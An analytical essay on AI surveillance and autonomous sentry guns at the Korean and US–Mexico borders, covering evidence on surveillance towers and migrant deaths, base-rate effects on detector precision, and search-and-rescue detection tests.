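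Koo accepts that more AI surveillance is the right direction, and perhaps an unavoidable stopgap given the birth rate. He wants South Korea to first improve its thermal cameras and intelligent CCTV, and secure routes for second-line troops to return to the fence. These seem reasonable conditions for the cut. The mobile units in Ahn's plan can make up for missing guards only if they still know where to go when the sensors fail. A trial could test that by switching the sensors off without warning.

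### Keeping guards out of the line of fire

Guards in a fixed post near an armed enemy may be shot. In the May 2020 exchange of fire, for example, North Korean rounds hit the wall of an occupied post. A state that can do the job equally well with a machine should not put a soldier there, because a machine, unlike a soldier, can be replaced.

On a policed border the benefit is less direct. *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures* (Treyger, Robbins and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 2016 CBP statement that its Integrated Fixed Towers near Nogales, Arizona, increased "situational awareness and officer safety". CBP based this on test results and feedback from agents. The claim is plausible, because an agent who knows that ten people are behind a ridge can call for help before driving there, but agents' feedback is weaker evidence than a fall in injuries would be.

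The safety argument justifies moving guards away from danger, but not letting a gun choose when to fire. An operator in a bunker is equally safe whether or not the gun waits for approval, and Velez-Green imagines the operators of the SGR-A1 working from a base as far away as Seoul. A soldier under fire may have to shoot quickly to survive, but an operator at a safe distance has time to wait and look again. Letting the gun fire automatically gives up some of this advantage. Neither kind of gun removes every soldier from danger, since somebody still has to maintain it and go out to meet whoever it has detected.

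Critics object that protecting soldiers makes it easier for governments to use force. Velez-Green quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, who warned in 2013 that autonomous weapons might result in "armed conflict no longer being a measure of last resort". The objection is stronger against weapons that can travel than against a gun fixed to a tower, which cannot be used to invade another country. But a fixed gun can still make its owner more willing to shoot a person if the owner no longer has to order a soldier to do it.

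### Watching ground that patrols rarely reach

One argument for using machines is that some border areas are too large for agents to patrol all at once. In the Border Patrol's Tucson sector in Arizona, the zones that touch the border stretch 262 miles and cover 6,515 square miles, according to Treyger and colleagues. Radar and cameras can watch day and night, so they should detect people whom patrols would miss and show agents where to go.

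The Los Angeles Times (2018) described 23 Integrated Fixed Towers across much of the Arizona border that could scan hundreds of square miles of rugged terrain. Newer towers need less human attention. According to Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego*, GDIT's models can monitor six to ten miles of terrain around the clock, whereas a single agent now sits in front of nearly a dozen screens. People are also bad at watching empty desert. According to Defense One, Texas governor Rick Perry spent $5 million in 2006 on border cameras that the public could watch online, and traffic to the website dropped steadily over the next three years.

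Coverage is continuous only while the equipment works. Internal Border Patrol memos, cited by Government Technology, showed that more than 30% of camera towers were out of order in 2024. Reason, an American magazine, reports that CBP officials expected a 23% shortfall in the towers' operating funds for that fiscal year. Officials told GAO that availability has since improved. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, nevertheless calls the towers "a theatrical system" and prefers an older method, in which agents drag tyres along a dirt road to smooth it and later look for footprints. This method is inexpensive and hard to disable, but it detects people only after they have passed.

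CBP says automation lets agents concentrate on enforcement, interception and humanitarian work. That is a benefit only if better detection changes what happens to the people detected, and few studies have tested whether it does.

### Fewer apprehensions near the fixed towers

Treyger and colleagues carried out the most detailed test at a research centre run by RAND, with funding from DHS. They counted how many people agents apprehended each month in each of the Border Patrol's roughly 700 zones along the southwest border. They treated a zone as covered if at least 30% of its area lay within a tower's detection radius. By this measure, Integrated Fixed Towers came to cover 27 zones between August 2015 and December 2018.

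Their main method, difference-in-differences, estimates a tower's effect as the change in apprehensions after it goes up minus the change over the same months in zones without one. This works only if apprehensions in both groups would have followed parallel trends without the towers. That was doubtful because Tucson had trends of its own, so the researchers also ran a model that let each sector follow a different path from year to year.

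In that model, fixed towers reduced apprehensions in their zones by about 27% (95% confidence interval 18% to 34%). The fall was still more than 20% when the researchers compared only zones within the Tucson sector. They then used a second method, comparing covered zones with an artificial zone built from uncovered ones with similar histories. This gave a 36% fall about two years after the first group of towers went up and a 59% fall within six months of the last group. The results for the three groups in between were not statistically significant.

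Press accounts can make this sound as if the towers stopped agents from doing their job. Defense One wrote that the placement of some towers had "hindered" apprehensions. But the study measured the number of apprehensions, not the share of crossers whom agents caught. The two are related in a simple way:

apprehensions = people crossing × share caught

Suppose 100 people cross a zone in a month and agents catch 40. After a tower goes up, apprehensions fall by 27%, to about 29. Agents may now be catching 29 of the same 100, which would mean the tower had failed. Or the number crossing may have fallen to 58, with the tower helping agents catch half of them. The study could not measure the number crossing and the share caught separately, because records of people who turned back or got away were too inconsistent.

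Treyger and colleagues think avoidance explains at least part of the fall. A senior CBP official based in Tucson told them that people "walk around the viewshed" of a new tower, the area visible from it. The Border Patrol may also have moved agents to places without towers, though the researchers doubt it would have moved them out of busy areas. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because anyone who walks around a tower and is caught in a neighboring zone raises the count there. The study may have used that zone for comparison, which would make the tower's effect look larger than it was.

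Apprehensions of Central Americans fell by more than half, while the study found no clear effect on Mexicans. The researchers had expected the reverse, because many Central Americans were seeking asylum and gave themselves up to agents. The researchers suggest that smugglers may have chosen the route.

Tethered balloons seemed to have the opposite effect. Zones watched from them had about 27% more apprehensions than expected (interval 11% to 44%), although the researchers rate this evidence as only moderate. Better detection may have outweighed avoidance in those zones. The analysis later appeared in a journal as *Quasi-Experimental Evaluations of Border-Enforcement Measures* (Robbins, Treyger and Chang, 2025), with the same main finding and similar cautions.

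The study predates most of the AI towers now in use. Better software might help agents catch more of the people who come within range, but smugglers would have just as much reason to avoid a tower they can see. The 27% drop in apprehensions is a success if people stayed at home instead of crossing, but if they walked round, the towers may only have made their journey longer.

### Longer routes and deaths in the desert

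Economists distinguish deterrence, where enforcement stops people from crossing, from diversion, where they cross somewhere else. *Strategic Choices of Migrants and Smugglers in the Central Mediterranean Sea* (2022) reviews earlier research on the US border with Mexico and cites evidence that enforcement had little effect on the total number of crossings but moved people to sectors where the journey was longer and riskier. A larger share of deaths then came from causes such as dehydration.

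This was partly deliberate. Boyce and Chambers (2021), in *The corral apparatus*, write that US officials have repeatedly said, in public and in archived documents, that they intended to funnel migrants towards remote and difficult routes. The hardship was supposed to discourage others from crossing. Jones, in *Prevention-by-Deterrence Policies Have Counterintuitive Relationship to Migrant Death Crisis*, dates the policy to the mid-1990s and notes that deaths in the Tucson sector stayed high even when fewer people were entering.

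Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, looked for the effect of surveillance in one busy corridor between Sonora and Arizona. They modelled the energy needed to walk across each part of the terrain, then compared this with changes in border infrastructure and the locations of deaths. The locations of surveillance equipment, migrants' routes and human remains were significantly correlated. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* reports that Chambers's maps show more bodies now being found in remote areas outside the towers' range. This is compatible with the many deaths that O'Donnell and Guo counted within range, because deaths can shift outwards while some still occur near towers. Defense One also mentions a 2025 study in which people who took other routes to avoid surveillance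 lost twice as much water.

The main weakness of this research is that it cannot easily separate the effect of the towers from that of everything else that changed. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* examines the effect of fencing in Arizona. It reports that DHS had put up about 613 miles of pedestrian fencing and vehicle barriers by April 2009, more than six years before the first towers in Treyger and colleagues' study. Boyce and Chambers model walls, checkpoints and towers as one system. Their results are evidence that the system is linked to where people die, but do not show how many deaths the towers alone have added.

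US officials have often blamed high temperatures instead. Chambers, Boyce and Martínez (2022) tested this in *Climate impact or policy choice?* by modelling where the human body can best regulate its temperature. If heat were the main reason for the rise in deaths, more remains should appear where people overheat fastest. But over time, remains were increasingly in places with less potential for heat stress, and earlier studies had found routes moving to higher ground with more shade. Heat still kills many people there, but long and difficult journeys seem to explain the change better. The finding weakens the officials' explanation, but it does not show that towers, rather than walls or patrols, made the journeys longer.

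Undark (2021) reports that deaths in southern Arizona rose from 220 per 100,000 apprehensions in 2016 to 318 in 2020. This ratio is not a reliable measure of the danger of each journey, because it would also rise if towers reduced apprehensions. If apprehensions fell by 27% across the whole area and deaths stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 220 to about 301. The towers covered only some zones, so their real effect on the ratio was probably smaller.

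Most of Chambers's work concerns Arizona. In *Little known 'virtual' border wall creates privacy, safety concerns, advocates say* (KPBS, 2023), he said that a new public map of the towers would let him extend it to California and Texas. The results may differ there, since the balloons that seemed to raise apprehensions were mostly in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas. For Arizona, there is fairly strong evidence that people avoid fixed towers, and weaker but consistent evidence that avoiding them leads to deaths.

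### Could an automatic gun prevent a war?

Velez-Green argues that sentry guns on the Korean border can make war less likely:

1. Leaders often start wars because they expect to gain something and think they have a good chance of winning.
2. A stronger defence lowers that chance.
3. Guns that fire unless an operator stops them defend the border better than soldiers, or than guns that wait for approval.
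4. Such guns therefore make a North Korean attack less likely.

He mostly compares kinds of defence. Soldiers get tired, lose morale and may act from fear or a wish for revenge. A gun that needs human approval to fire avoids some of these problems, but an operator who controls several guns can lose track when many attackers come at once or from different directions. A sniper can escape in the time it takes to approve a shot. South Korea's defenders are thinly spread and have to hold the line until reinforcements arrive, with Seoul only 35 miles to the south.

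Velez-Green's account of how a gun could help is reasonable, but he gives no example of one that has deterred an attack. With its range of 800 metres, an SGR-A1 could make a small raid much riskier, but it would add little to the dangers North Korea's leaders would already face in a full-scale war. He also assumes that the guns would support thousands of soldiers holding the line. Ahn's plan would remove most of those soldiers, so the line might not deter attacks as well after the cut, even if Velez-Green is right about the guns.

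Velez-Green limits his proposal to defensive guns that are fixed in place and have a short range, so that they cannot support an invasion. He would use them only where a state can keep civilians out, and he thinks they would "surely do more harm than good" on the US border with Mexico. South Korea may find that condition harder to meet from 2027, when DW reports that it will let farmers and residents closer to the border. He also wants operators to be able to switch a gun off, either by signal or with a control on the machine, but admits that this would probably come too late for the first people the gun shot by mistake.

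He treats such a mistake as a tragedy for the victims, but it could also start the fighting the gun was supposed to prevent. Choi warns that imperfect military AI could cause unintended escalation in Korea, and that faster decisions leave less time to communicate with the other side. Her warning covers military AI in general, and the risk from a sentry gun depends partly on where it stands. The military boundary runs roughly through the middle of the DMZ, about 2 km from either edge, so an SGR-A1 on the southern edge could not aim effectively at anyone across the boundary. Its most likely victims would be defectors, South Korean patrols and North Korean soldiers who had crossed the line by accident or on purpose. A gun posted further forward might be able to hit people on the other side.

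A stray shot does not always lead to war. The exchange of fire in May 2020 ended with South Korea's return fire, although it was unclear whether the first shots were deliberate. But people made each decision that morning, and the South Korean side took 20 minutes before trying to shoot back. An automatic gun that returned fire would remove much of that delay, which would help in a real attack but be dangerous if the first shots were a mistake. The off switch offers little protection, because North Korea could respond to the gun's first burst before an operator had stopped the second.

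## What accuracy means when intruders are rare

A vendor's claim that its border system is 95% accurate could mean that the software reports 95 of every 100 intruders, that 95 of every 100 alerts are correct, or that the software correctly labels 95 of every 100 objects it observes. A system can do well by one of these measures and badly by the others. If only two of 1,000 objects are intruders, software that misses both and raises 48 false alarms still labels 95% of the objects correctly.

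### The four rates

Every object that passes a sensor ends up in one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an intruder that the system reports, and a false negative (FN) is an intruder that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a report of something else, such as a cow, and a true negative (TN) is a cow that the system rightly ignores. The rates are shares of these groups:

- detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)
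- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)

An agency can estimate precision by sending someone to check each alert. It cannot calculate the detection rate from its own records, because they leave out intruders nobody noticed. In the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), Border Patrol officials acknowledged that they could not easily find out how many people had tried to cross. The same gap in the data limited Treyger and colleagues' study of fixed towers. Testers can estimate the detection rate by having a known number of people walk past the sensors.

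Precision follows from the other three rates. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, b the base rate and N the number of objects. Then b × N objects are intruders, and the system reports d × b × N of them. The remaining (1 − b) × N objects produce f × (1 − b) × N false alarms. Precision is the number of true reports divided by the number of all reports, and N cancels:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

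This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alert given an intruder into the probability of an intruder given an alert.

### An invented tower

A hypothetical tower observes 1,000 moving objects a day, two of which are intruders. It detects 95% of intruders and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On an average day it raises 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alerts and 998 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false ones. Its precision is 1.9 / 21.9, or about 9%, so agents who answer every alert make more than ten wasted journeys for each intruder they find.

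This tower labels 98% of objects correctly. A broken tower that never raised an alert would be 99.8% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the two intruders. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, describes the same problem in software that detects attacks on computer networks. Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by all objects, so when there are a huge number of true negatives, they almost entirely determine the result. Erbacher adds that a true negative has no value. That is fair for a harmless packet of data, but less so for a gun, where a true negative may be a person whom the system rightly left alone. Even so, there are too many true negatives for accuracy to be informative.

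The 9% is surprising only if one forgets how rare intruders are. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) notes that this mistake, the base-rate fallacy, is particularly common with detectors of rare events. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats a medical example from the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Even if the test catches every case, about 99% of positive results are wrong. The researchers in the 2022 study made the same mistake with their detector of malicious commands, which raised far more false positives than they had expected, and they worked out the reason only later.

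Older border sensors had a similar precision. The Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, examined alerts from three southwestern sectors on five days in 2005. Buried seismic and magnetic sensors, which used no AI, had raised 29,710 of them. Staff established the cause of only 38% of the alerts, because the message came late, no agent was free or the agent took too long to arrive. Of the alerts with a known cause, 92% came from something other than an illegal crossing, such as local traffic, trains or animals, so precision was about 8%. The inspectors assumed that few of the unexplained alerts were crossings. They may have underestimated the number, since people crossing illegally are more likely than animals to have left before an agent arrives.

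On the quieter border with Canada, 0.24% of sensor alerts (five of 2,077) led to an apprehension, compared with 0.85% (252 alerts) in the southwest. A lower base rate of intruders probably explains part of the difference.

The base rate can also change while the software stays the same. If people learn to avoid the invented tower, as they seem to have done in Arizona, and only one intruder a day comes past, its precision falls to 4.5%. Test data often overstate precision. Erbacher mentions a data set in which 40% of the items were attacks. With that share of intruders, the tower would have a precision of 97%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and detection rate for rare events, but warns that both can mislead if the test contains too many of those events.

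The example also overstates the software's accuracy by assuming that it can tell an intruder from anyone else. At best, a real tower recognises a person. A nonprofit's wildlife cameras in Arizona's San Rafael Valley, near the Mexican border, have taken thousands of pictures of cattle but detected people just over 1,000 times in three years. Fronteras Desk's *Nonprofit's cameras reveal how the border wall in Arizona affects wildlife migration* reports that 75% of those detections were of Border Patrol agents or crews building border infrastructure. A flawless person detector that raised an alert for each detection would have had a precision of at most 25% for intruders, and less if the remaining detections included hikers or ranchers.

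### Fewer false alarms, more misses

The table shows results for the hypothetical tower over 100 days, with 200 intruders and 99,800 other objects, at four threshold scores for an alert. The scores of intruders and of other objects are assumed to follow two slightly overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Intruders missed | False alarms | Precision |
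|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 2 | 9,980 | 2% |
| As in the example | 95% | 2% | 10 | 1,996 | 9% |
| High | 73% | 0.1% | 54 | 100 | 59% |
| Very high | 49% | 0.01% | 102 | 10 | 91% |

For nine out of ten alerts to be correct, the tower has to miss about half of the intruders. Changing the threshold can't avoid this trade-off, because it adds no information. A sharper image might avoid it by moving the two curves further apart.

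A detection threshold that works well at one location may produce too many false alerts at another. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested software that could help drones find missing hikers. They set the threshold at one location to meet a target number of false detections, then used it unchanged at new locations, where a standard detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many as the target. The same increase would raise the tower's 20 false alerts a day to between 34 and 68. A fixed tower has an advantage because technicians can adjust its threshold on site, though they may have to do so again when the season changes.

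### Why two cameras in fog are not two checks

An agency can also raise precision by adding a second check, such as another camera. Suppose this check passes 90% of the tower's true alerts and 10% of its false ones. About 1.7 true and 2.0 false alerts a day remain, so precision rises from 9% to about 46%. But the detection rate falls to 85.5%, and the system misses 29 intruders in 100 days instead of 10.

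This calculation works only if the checks err independently, meaning that the second check is no more likely to misidentify an object the first got wrong than any other object. Two cameras in the same fog do not meet this condition because their images lack the same details. A bush that looks like a person in one image will probably look like a person in the other.

Suppose one day in ten is foggy. On clear days, the first camera wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless objects and the second would wrongly confirm 4%. In fog, those rates rise to 15.5% and 64%. Averaged over all days, the error rates are still the 2% and 10% used above. However, the number of false alerts that get through both cameras is only 0.2 on a clear day and about 99 on a foggy day. That averages ten a day instead of two, which lowers precision from 46% to about 15%, even if fog hides no intruders.

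A second sensor is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. Wind can make a bush look like a moving person to radar, but a thermal camera will usually show that the bush is cold. Venkat and Anjali tried a second check that used the same pictures, in which a larger model on the ground re-scored the 16 most promising image crops from each frame. This raised the detection rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but the fall in false detections, from 0.86 to 0.64 per frame, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment shows that a second look can find more people without reliably removing false alarms, but it does not show that the shared pictures were the reason.

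The number of false alarms also depends on how a system combines its checks. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that compares people's data with 1,000 suspicious attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. An innocent person has almost no chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance. But if matching any 15 is enough, the system flags about 226 innocent people in a city of a million, and correlations between the attributes make false alerts more common. Likewise, a border network that raises an alert whenever either of two sensors does will produce more false alarms than one sensor alone. Two independent sensors like the tower's would produce about 40 a day.

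With a weapon, the second check may be a human operator. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes what happens when the operator and the machine each judge whether a target is protected and either can block the attack. The weapon strikes a protected person only if both are wrong. If the machine errs on 2% of protected people and the operator on 10%, both err on 0.2%, provided that their errors are independent. If the operator always repeats the machine's mistakes, both err on 2%. Either can also block a lawful attack by mistake, which is a military disadvantage.

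### Four things sold as accuracy

The rates above measure correct classification. Correct identification is a separate matter, because a farmer and an infiltrator are both people.

A location is correct when the point on the map matches the place on the ground. If a sensor's compass is off by half a degree, a person 2 km away appears about 17 metres from their true position. Agents in a truck would hardly notice, but the error could be serious if someone fired a mortar round at those coordinates. A gun that aims along its own camera's line of sight does not need the map. It only has to hit the point it aims at, which depends on the barrel, the mount, the ammunition and the wind.

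In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman argues that promoters of automated targeting systematically confuse hitting a designated target with choosing a legitimate one. One case she discusses is a 2010 American strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that killed 23 unarmed civilians. The forces had mistaken them for a threat, so a more precise weapon would not have saved them. Precision still has some value, since a more precise gun is less likely to hit bystanders.

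### An alert and a shot

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) considers judges who set bail. Demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well is one error, and releasing someone who then fails to appear or commits a crime is another. The study's method can weight the two errors differently.

The same reasoning gives a rule for the border. Let M be the cost of missing an intruder, F the cost of acting against someone harmless, and p the probability that an alert is correct. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

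p > F / (F + M)

When the action is to send a patrol, F is usually a wasted drive. If missing an intruder is 50 times worse than that, agents should go whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%, so the tower's 9% is more than enough. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* supports the same choice in computer security, accepting extra false positives for human analysts to sift rather than risking a missed attack.

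When the action is to fire, F is the death or injury of a harmless person. Someone who thinks this is 1,000 times worse than letting an intruder reach the next guard should require p to exceed 99.9%. The weights are moral judgements, and many people would refuse to put a number on them. The rule also assumes that shooting a real intruder would be justified, which is often false. Even so, neither the tower's 9% nor the 46% it reaches with a second check comes close to justifying a shot under this rule.

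To reach 99.9% precision at the tower's base rate while still detecting 95% of intruders, software could raise only one false alarm for about every 525,000 harmless objects, or roughly one every 17 months. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, testers would need to record about 1.6 million harmless objects, or more than four years of traffic, without a single false alarm.

Keeping civilians and animals out would raise the base rate of intruders, making the required false-alarm rate easier to meet. If half of all objects were intruders, one false alarm per 1,050 harmless objects would be low enough. This supports Velez-Green's argument for limiting automatic guns to closed zones, but only while the zones stay closed.

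### What a published figure has to include

The safest course is to publish the four counts, or at least the formula for each rate, because researchers use the same names for different things. Erbacher found several conflicting definitions of "false alarm rate" in papers on network security. Depending on which one a vendor chose, the invented tower would have a false-alarm rate of 2% (the share of harmless objects it flags), 91% (the share of its alerts that are false), 5% (the share of intruders it misses), 3.5% (the average of 2% and 5%) or 7% (their sum). Its "detection rate" could be 95%, 98% or 9%.

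*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) singles out the unit and the base rate as pitfalls when comparing detectors. For a border system, the publisher should give at least six things:

- The unit in which the test counted errors. Venkat and Anjali's 0.64 false detections per frame comes to about 77 a minute at two frames a second, but the same rock can appear in many frames, so the number of separate alerts is unknown. In the Inspector General's sample, 57% of camera reports in the southwest led to apprehensions, compared with less than 1% of sensor alerts. But operators filed a camera report only after seeing something suspicious, while the sensors reported everything.
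- The test site, and whether the software had already trained on pictures from it. In an exploratory comparison, Venkat and Anjali's thermal detector found 32.7% of people when the training and test images came from the same recordings, and 12.3% when they did not. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) recommends comparing the test data with the conditions expected in use, and doing so separately for each class of object.
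- The weather, season and time of day. An average over the year can hide a foggy day on which the system hardly works.
- The range, and whether the software was detecting or classifying at that distance.
- The base rate in the test and the one expected at the border, together with the daily number of objects. Erbacher calculates that a system which wrongly flags only 0.37% of network packets could raise more than 440,000 false alarms an hour.
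- The threshold, which must be the same for every rate. Otherwise a vendor could advertise the 99% detection rate from the first row of the table alongside the 0.01% false-alarm rate from the last, although no single setting achieves both.

A buyer who knows the local base rate, and the detection and false-alarm rates measured under local conditions, can use Bayes' rule to work out what share of alerts will be correct. The published claims for sentry guns mostly give only ranges, so they are not enough for this calculation.

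## How often detectors err in remote terrain

Some of the most detailed public tests of software that finds people in remote terrain come from search and rescue. Rescuers use drones to search for lost hikers in forests and mountains, and researchers publish how many people the software finds and how often it mistakes something else for a person. As on a border, people are rare, appear small in the image and may be behind vegetation. But a drone films from above, sometimes over ground it has never covered before, while a border tower films the same landscape from the side every day and often has radar as well. Error rates from the drone tests therefore can't be applied to towers, but the tests show what makes the software fail, and several of those causes also affect towers.

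### Testing on ground the software has not seen

A drone takes many almost identical pictures within a few seconds. If researchers randomly split these pictures into training and test groups, the same people on the same patch of ground can appear in both, and the software can score well by recognising scenes it has memorised. Venkat and Anjali found this problem in two public collections. In HIT-UAV, a set of 2,898 thermal images, all 39 recordings they could distinguish had frames in both groups. In one release of HERIDAL, which shows people in mountain terrain, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images.

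They therefore never split images from the same recording or place between training, threshold setting and testing. With the thermal images, they trained the software on some recordings, set its threshold on others, and tested it without further changes on recordings not used in either step. They did the same with 15 locations from HERIDAL. They rotated the groups so that each served as the test once, and wrote down the main evaluations before running them, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

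One small thermal detector's detection rate fell from 32.7% on the published split to 12.3% on new recordings, and a second version's rate fell from 25.2% to 6.5%. Shared recordings may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers chose some settings using images that later served as test images, and inferred where each recording began and ended from frame numbers. Even so, a buyer who relied on the published split could expect more than twice the detection rate that the software achieves on new recordings.

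That small detector was the researchers' own. A standard detector, YOLO11n, did much better. On unseen thermal recordings, it found 54.5% of people (95% interval 49.9% to 58.9%) and made 0.14 false detections per frame. Both researchers work for Numberz.ai, which funded the study, but they report that their own detector performed worse.

The thermal images averaged more than four people per frame, which is crowded compared with a remote border. The standard detector therefore made about 2.3 correct detections per frame and 0.14 false ones, a precision of about 94%. If only one frame in 1,000 contained a person and the rate of false detections stayed the same, about one detection in 260 would be correct.

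A tower sees each walker in many frames, so a detection rate of 54.5% per frame does not mean that it would miss nearly half of them. If detections were independent from frame to frame, five frames would be enough to detect 98% of people, but someone who is behind a bush in one frame is probably still behind it in the next.

The mountain images are the better test of unfamiliar ground, since the thermal recordings may all come from the same few sites. Venkat and Anjali set the threshold to allow 0.5 false detections per frame. At new locations, the standard detector made 0.87 false detections per frame and found 45.1% of the people. In an earlier run of the same procedure, it made 1.70 and found 52.6%. The researchers had changed computers and software versions between runs, so it is unclear why the results differed so much. An agency would be wise to repeat its acceptance tests whenever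 a supplier retrains the software, even if the supplier describes the model as unchanged.

### A walker in red and a person sitting still

Venkat and Anjali also flew a drone over a trail that none of the models had been trained on, and checked whether the person there was among the software's 16 strongest candidates. This measure is generous because it counts a success even if the other 15 candidates are all wrong.

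In one test, a person in red walked along bright gravel 117.5 m below the drone. When the software shrank the whole picture to a sixth of its width before searching it, it picked out the walker as a candidate in 1.8% of samples. When it searched the picture at full resolution in 24 tiles, it did so in 91.7%. But at a height of 9.3 m, the rate for the tiled search was only 3.8%, probably because a person that close looked far bigger than the people in the software's training images. A tower may have to watch a track at its foot and a ridge kilometres away, and one setting may not suit both. A camera's resolution is also a poor guide to performance unless the supplier states how much of it the software uses.

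The software did much worse when a person in earth-coloured clothes kept still. The person was filmed lying in the open from a height of 117 m, sitting by a tree from 90 m and half under the canopy from 60 m. The standard detector had the person among its candidates in at most 7.5% of samples. A bright vest raised this to as much as 100% at 90 m and 95% at 60 m, so the picture contained enough detail to find someone at those heights. At 117 m, neither detector got above 33% even with the vest. Dull clothing was probably a large part of the problem, although the samples were small and the pose and background also varied.

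These results come from colour video of one or two people at one site on two afternoons, and a thermal camera might have found the person in earth tones. But they are still worrying for border protection, because people who are hiding or have collapsed from thirst stay still.

### 18,759 images and four leads

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on a mountain trail in Nara, Japan, on 10 April 2023. According to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023), the local authorities did not use drones at first because of the dense tree canopy. Her family then hired private teams, whose drones collected 98.9 gigabytes of photos and video.

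Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, ran two kinds of software on this material, one of which was a detector trained on HERIDAL. On the HERIDAL test images, the detector found 84.0% of people with a precision of 78.6%. Under a different rule for counting a box on the image as a hit, those figures were 91.4% and 82.8%, and its overall performance was statistically level with that of the best published model.

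During the search, this detector marked possible people in 1,377 of 18,759 images. Reviewers checked all of these, along with 1,522 images marked by a less fully trained version, and sent four to the search teams. The other program, which looked for unusual colours, produced 5,234 candidate images, and the reviewers sent none of them to the teams. Wu-Murad was still missing when Manzini and Murphy wrote their paper.

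Nobody knows whether the missing woman was in any of the pictures, so the detector's failure to find her can't be used to calculate a miss rate. The search team provides better evidence because its members did appear in the images. The detector routinely missed them while labelling bushes, rocks and branches as people. Manzini and Murphy do not give a detection rate for the searchers, so it is unknown how far the detector's performance fell from the benchmark.

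They offer a convincing explanation. People in the benchmark collections often wear bright, clean clothes, stand in the open and hold drone controllers, whereas a missing person is often muddy and sheltering. Copied test images might also have raised the benchmark score, but Venkat and Anjali found the copies in a modified release and make no claim about other releases.

A border agency could make the same mistake by testing its towers with its own staff. Agents who walk upright across open ground at an arranged time are easier to detect than people who have planned a route to avoid the tower.

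### A manhunt in a German forest

A search for someone who is hiding on purpose is closer to border work. In April 2025, police believed that a murder suspect had fled into the forest around Weitefeld, a village in western Germany. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) describes how an aircraft photographed the area from about 300 m, with each pixel covering about 4 cm of ground. Over five days, 160 volunteers examined 10,659 images and marked 405 things that looked out of place. Police inspected 238 of them, sending divers into ponds and clearing undergrowth, but none led to the suspect. One was an old barrel full of soil, and another was a tarpaulin shelter that children had possibly built.

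The researchers then tested automatic detectors on the same images, looking for any unusual patch of colour rather than for people specifically. Three detectors using neural networks found fewer than 30% of the marked items, with a precision below 3.5%. Three that relied on colour statistics found nearly all of them, but with a precision below 0.75%. The researchers also trained YOLOv12, a newer relative of the detector Venkat and Anjali used, to recognise people, shelters and objects. It failed completely, with an average confidence of 0.016%.

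The researchers measured precision in pixels, which makes the figures look worse than a count of alerts would. A precision of 3.5% means that about one flagged pixel in 29 lay inside the box around a marked item. A detector was credited with finding an item if it flagged just one pixel inside the box, so a program that flags pixels all over the picture can easily reach a detection rate near 100%. The neural networks had not been trained on forests. The list of items included only what volunteers had noticed with the help of one of the colour-statistics programs, so items that everyone overlooked were not counted as misses.

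In August the suspect's body turned up in a field about 200 m beyond the end of the flight plan. He had died in an underground water pipe, and heavy rain had later washed the body out. No detector could have found him in the aerial images. A tower also can't detect a person if the ground hides them from its sensors. A detection rate measured only on people in view therefore overstates the share of all crossers the tower would find.

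### How one drone found 38 of 42 hidden people

A drone built at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, did far better in forests. *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2021) reports that it found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments. It found 30 of 34 people and raised one false alert on flights along fixed paths. When it could go back and check a weak signal from another direction, it found all eight people with no false alerts.

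The drone flies 30 m in a straight line and takes a thermal picture every metre. A person hidden by leaves from one position may be partly visible from the next. Software lines the pictures up on the forest floor and averages them. A warm body on the ground stays in the same place in every aligned picture, so it stands out in the average, while the branches above it shift and blur. On recordings from earlier flights, combining 30 pictures raised average precision from 62.2% to 92.8%. Average precision is a score that covers both misses and false alarms over a range of thresholds.

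Finding 38 of the 42 people is strong evidence that a detector can work in dense forest, but it gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the 42 people were independent tests, a true rate anywhere from about 78% to 96% would be compatible with this result.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The flights along fixed paths covered about six hectares and produced one false alert, or about 17 per square kilometre. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below one to above 90. On the test flights, 97% of alerts were correct, partly because the area was full of people. With only one hidden person and 17 false alerts per square kilometre, about 5% would be correct. Checking weak signals twice might reduce false alerts, though eight people are too few to show by how much.

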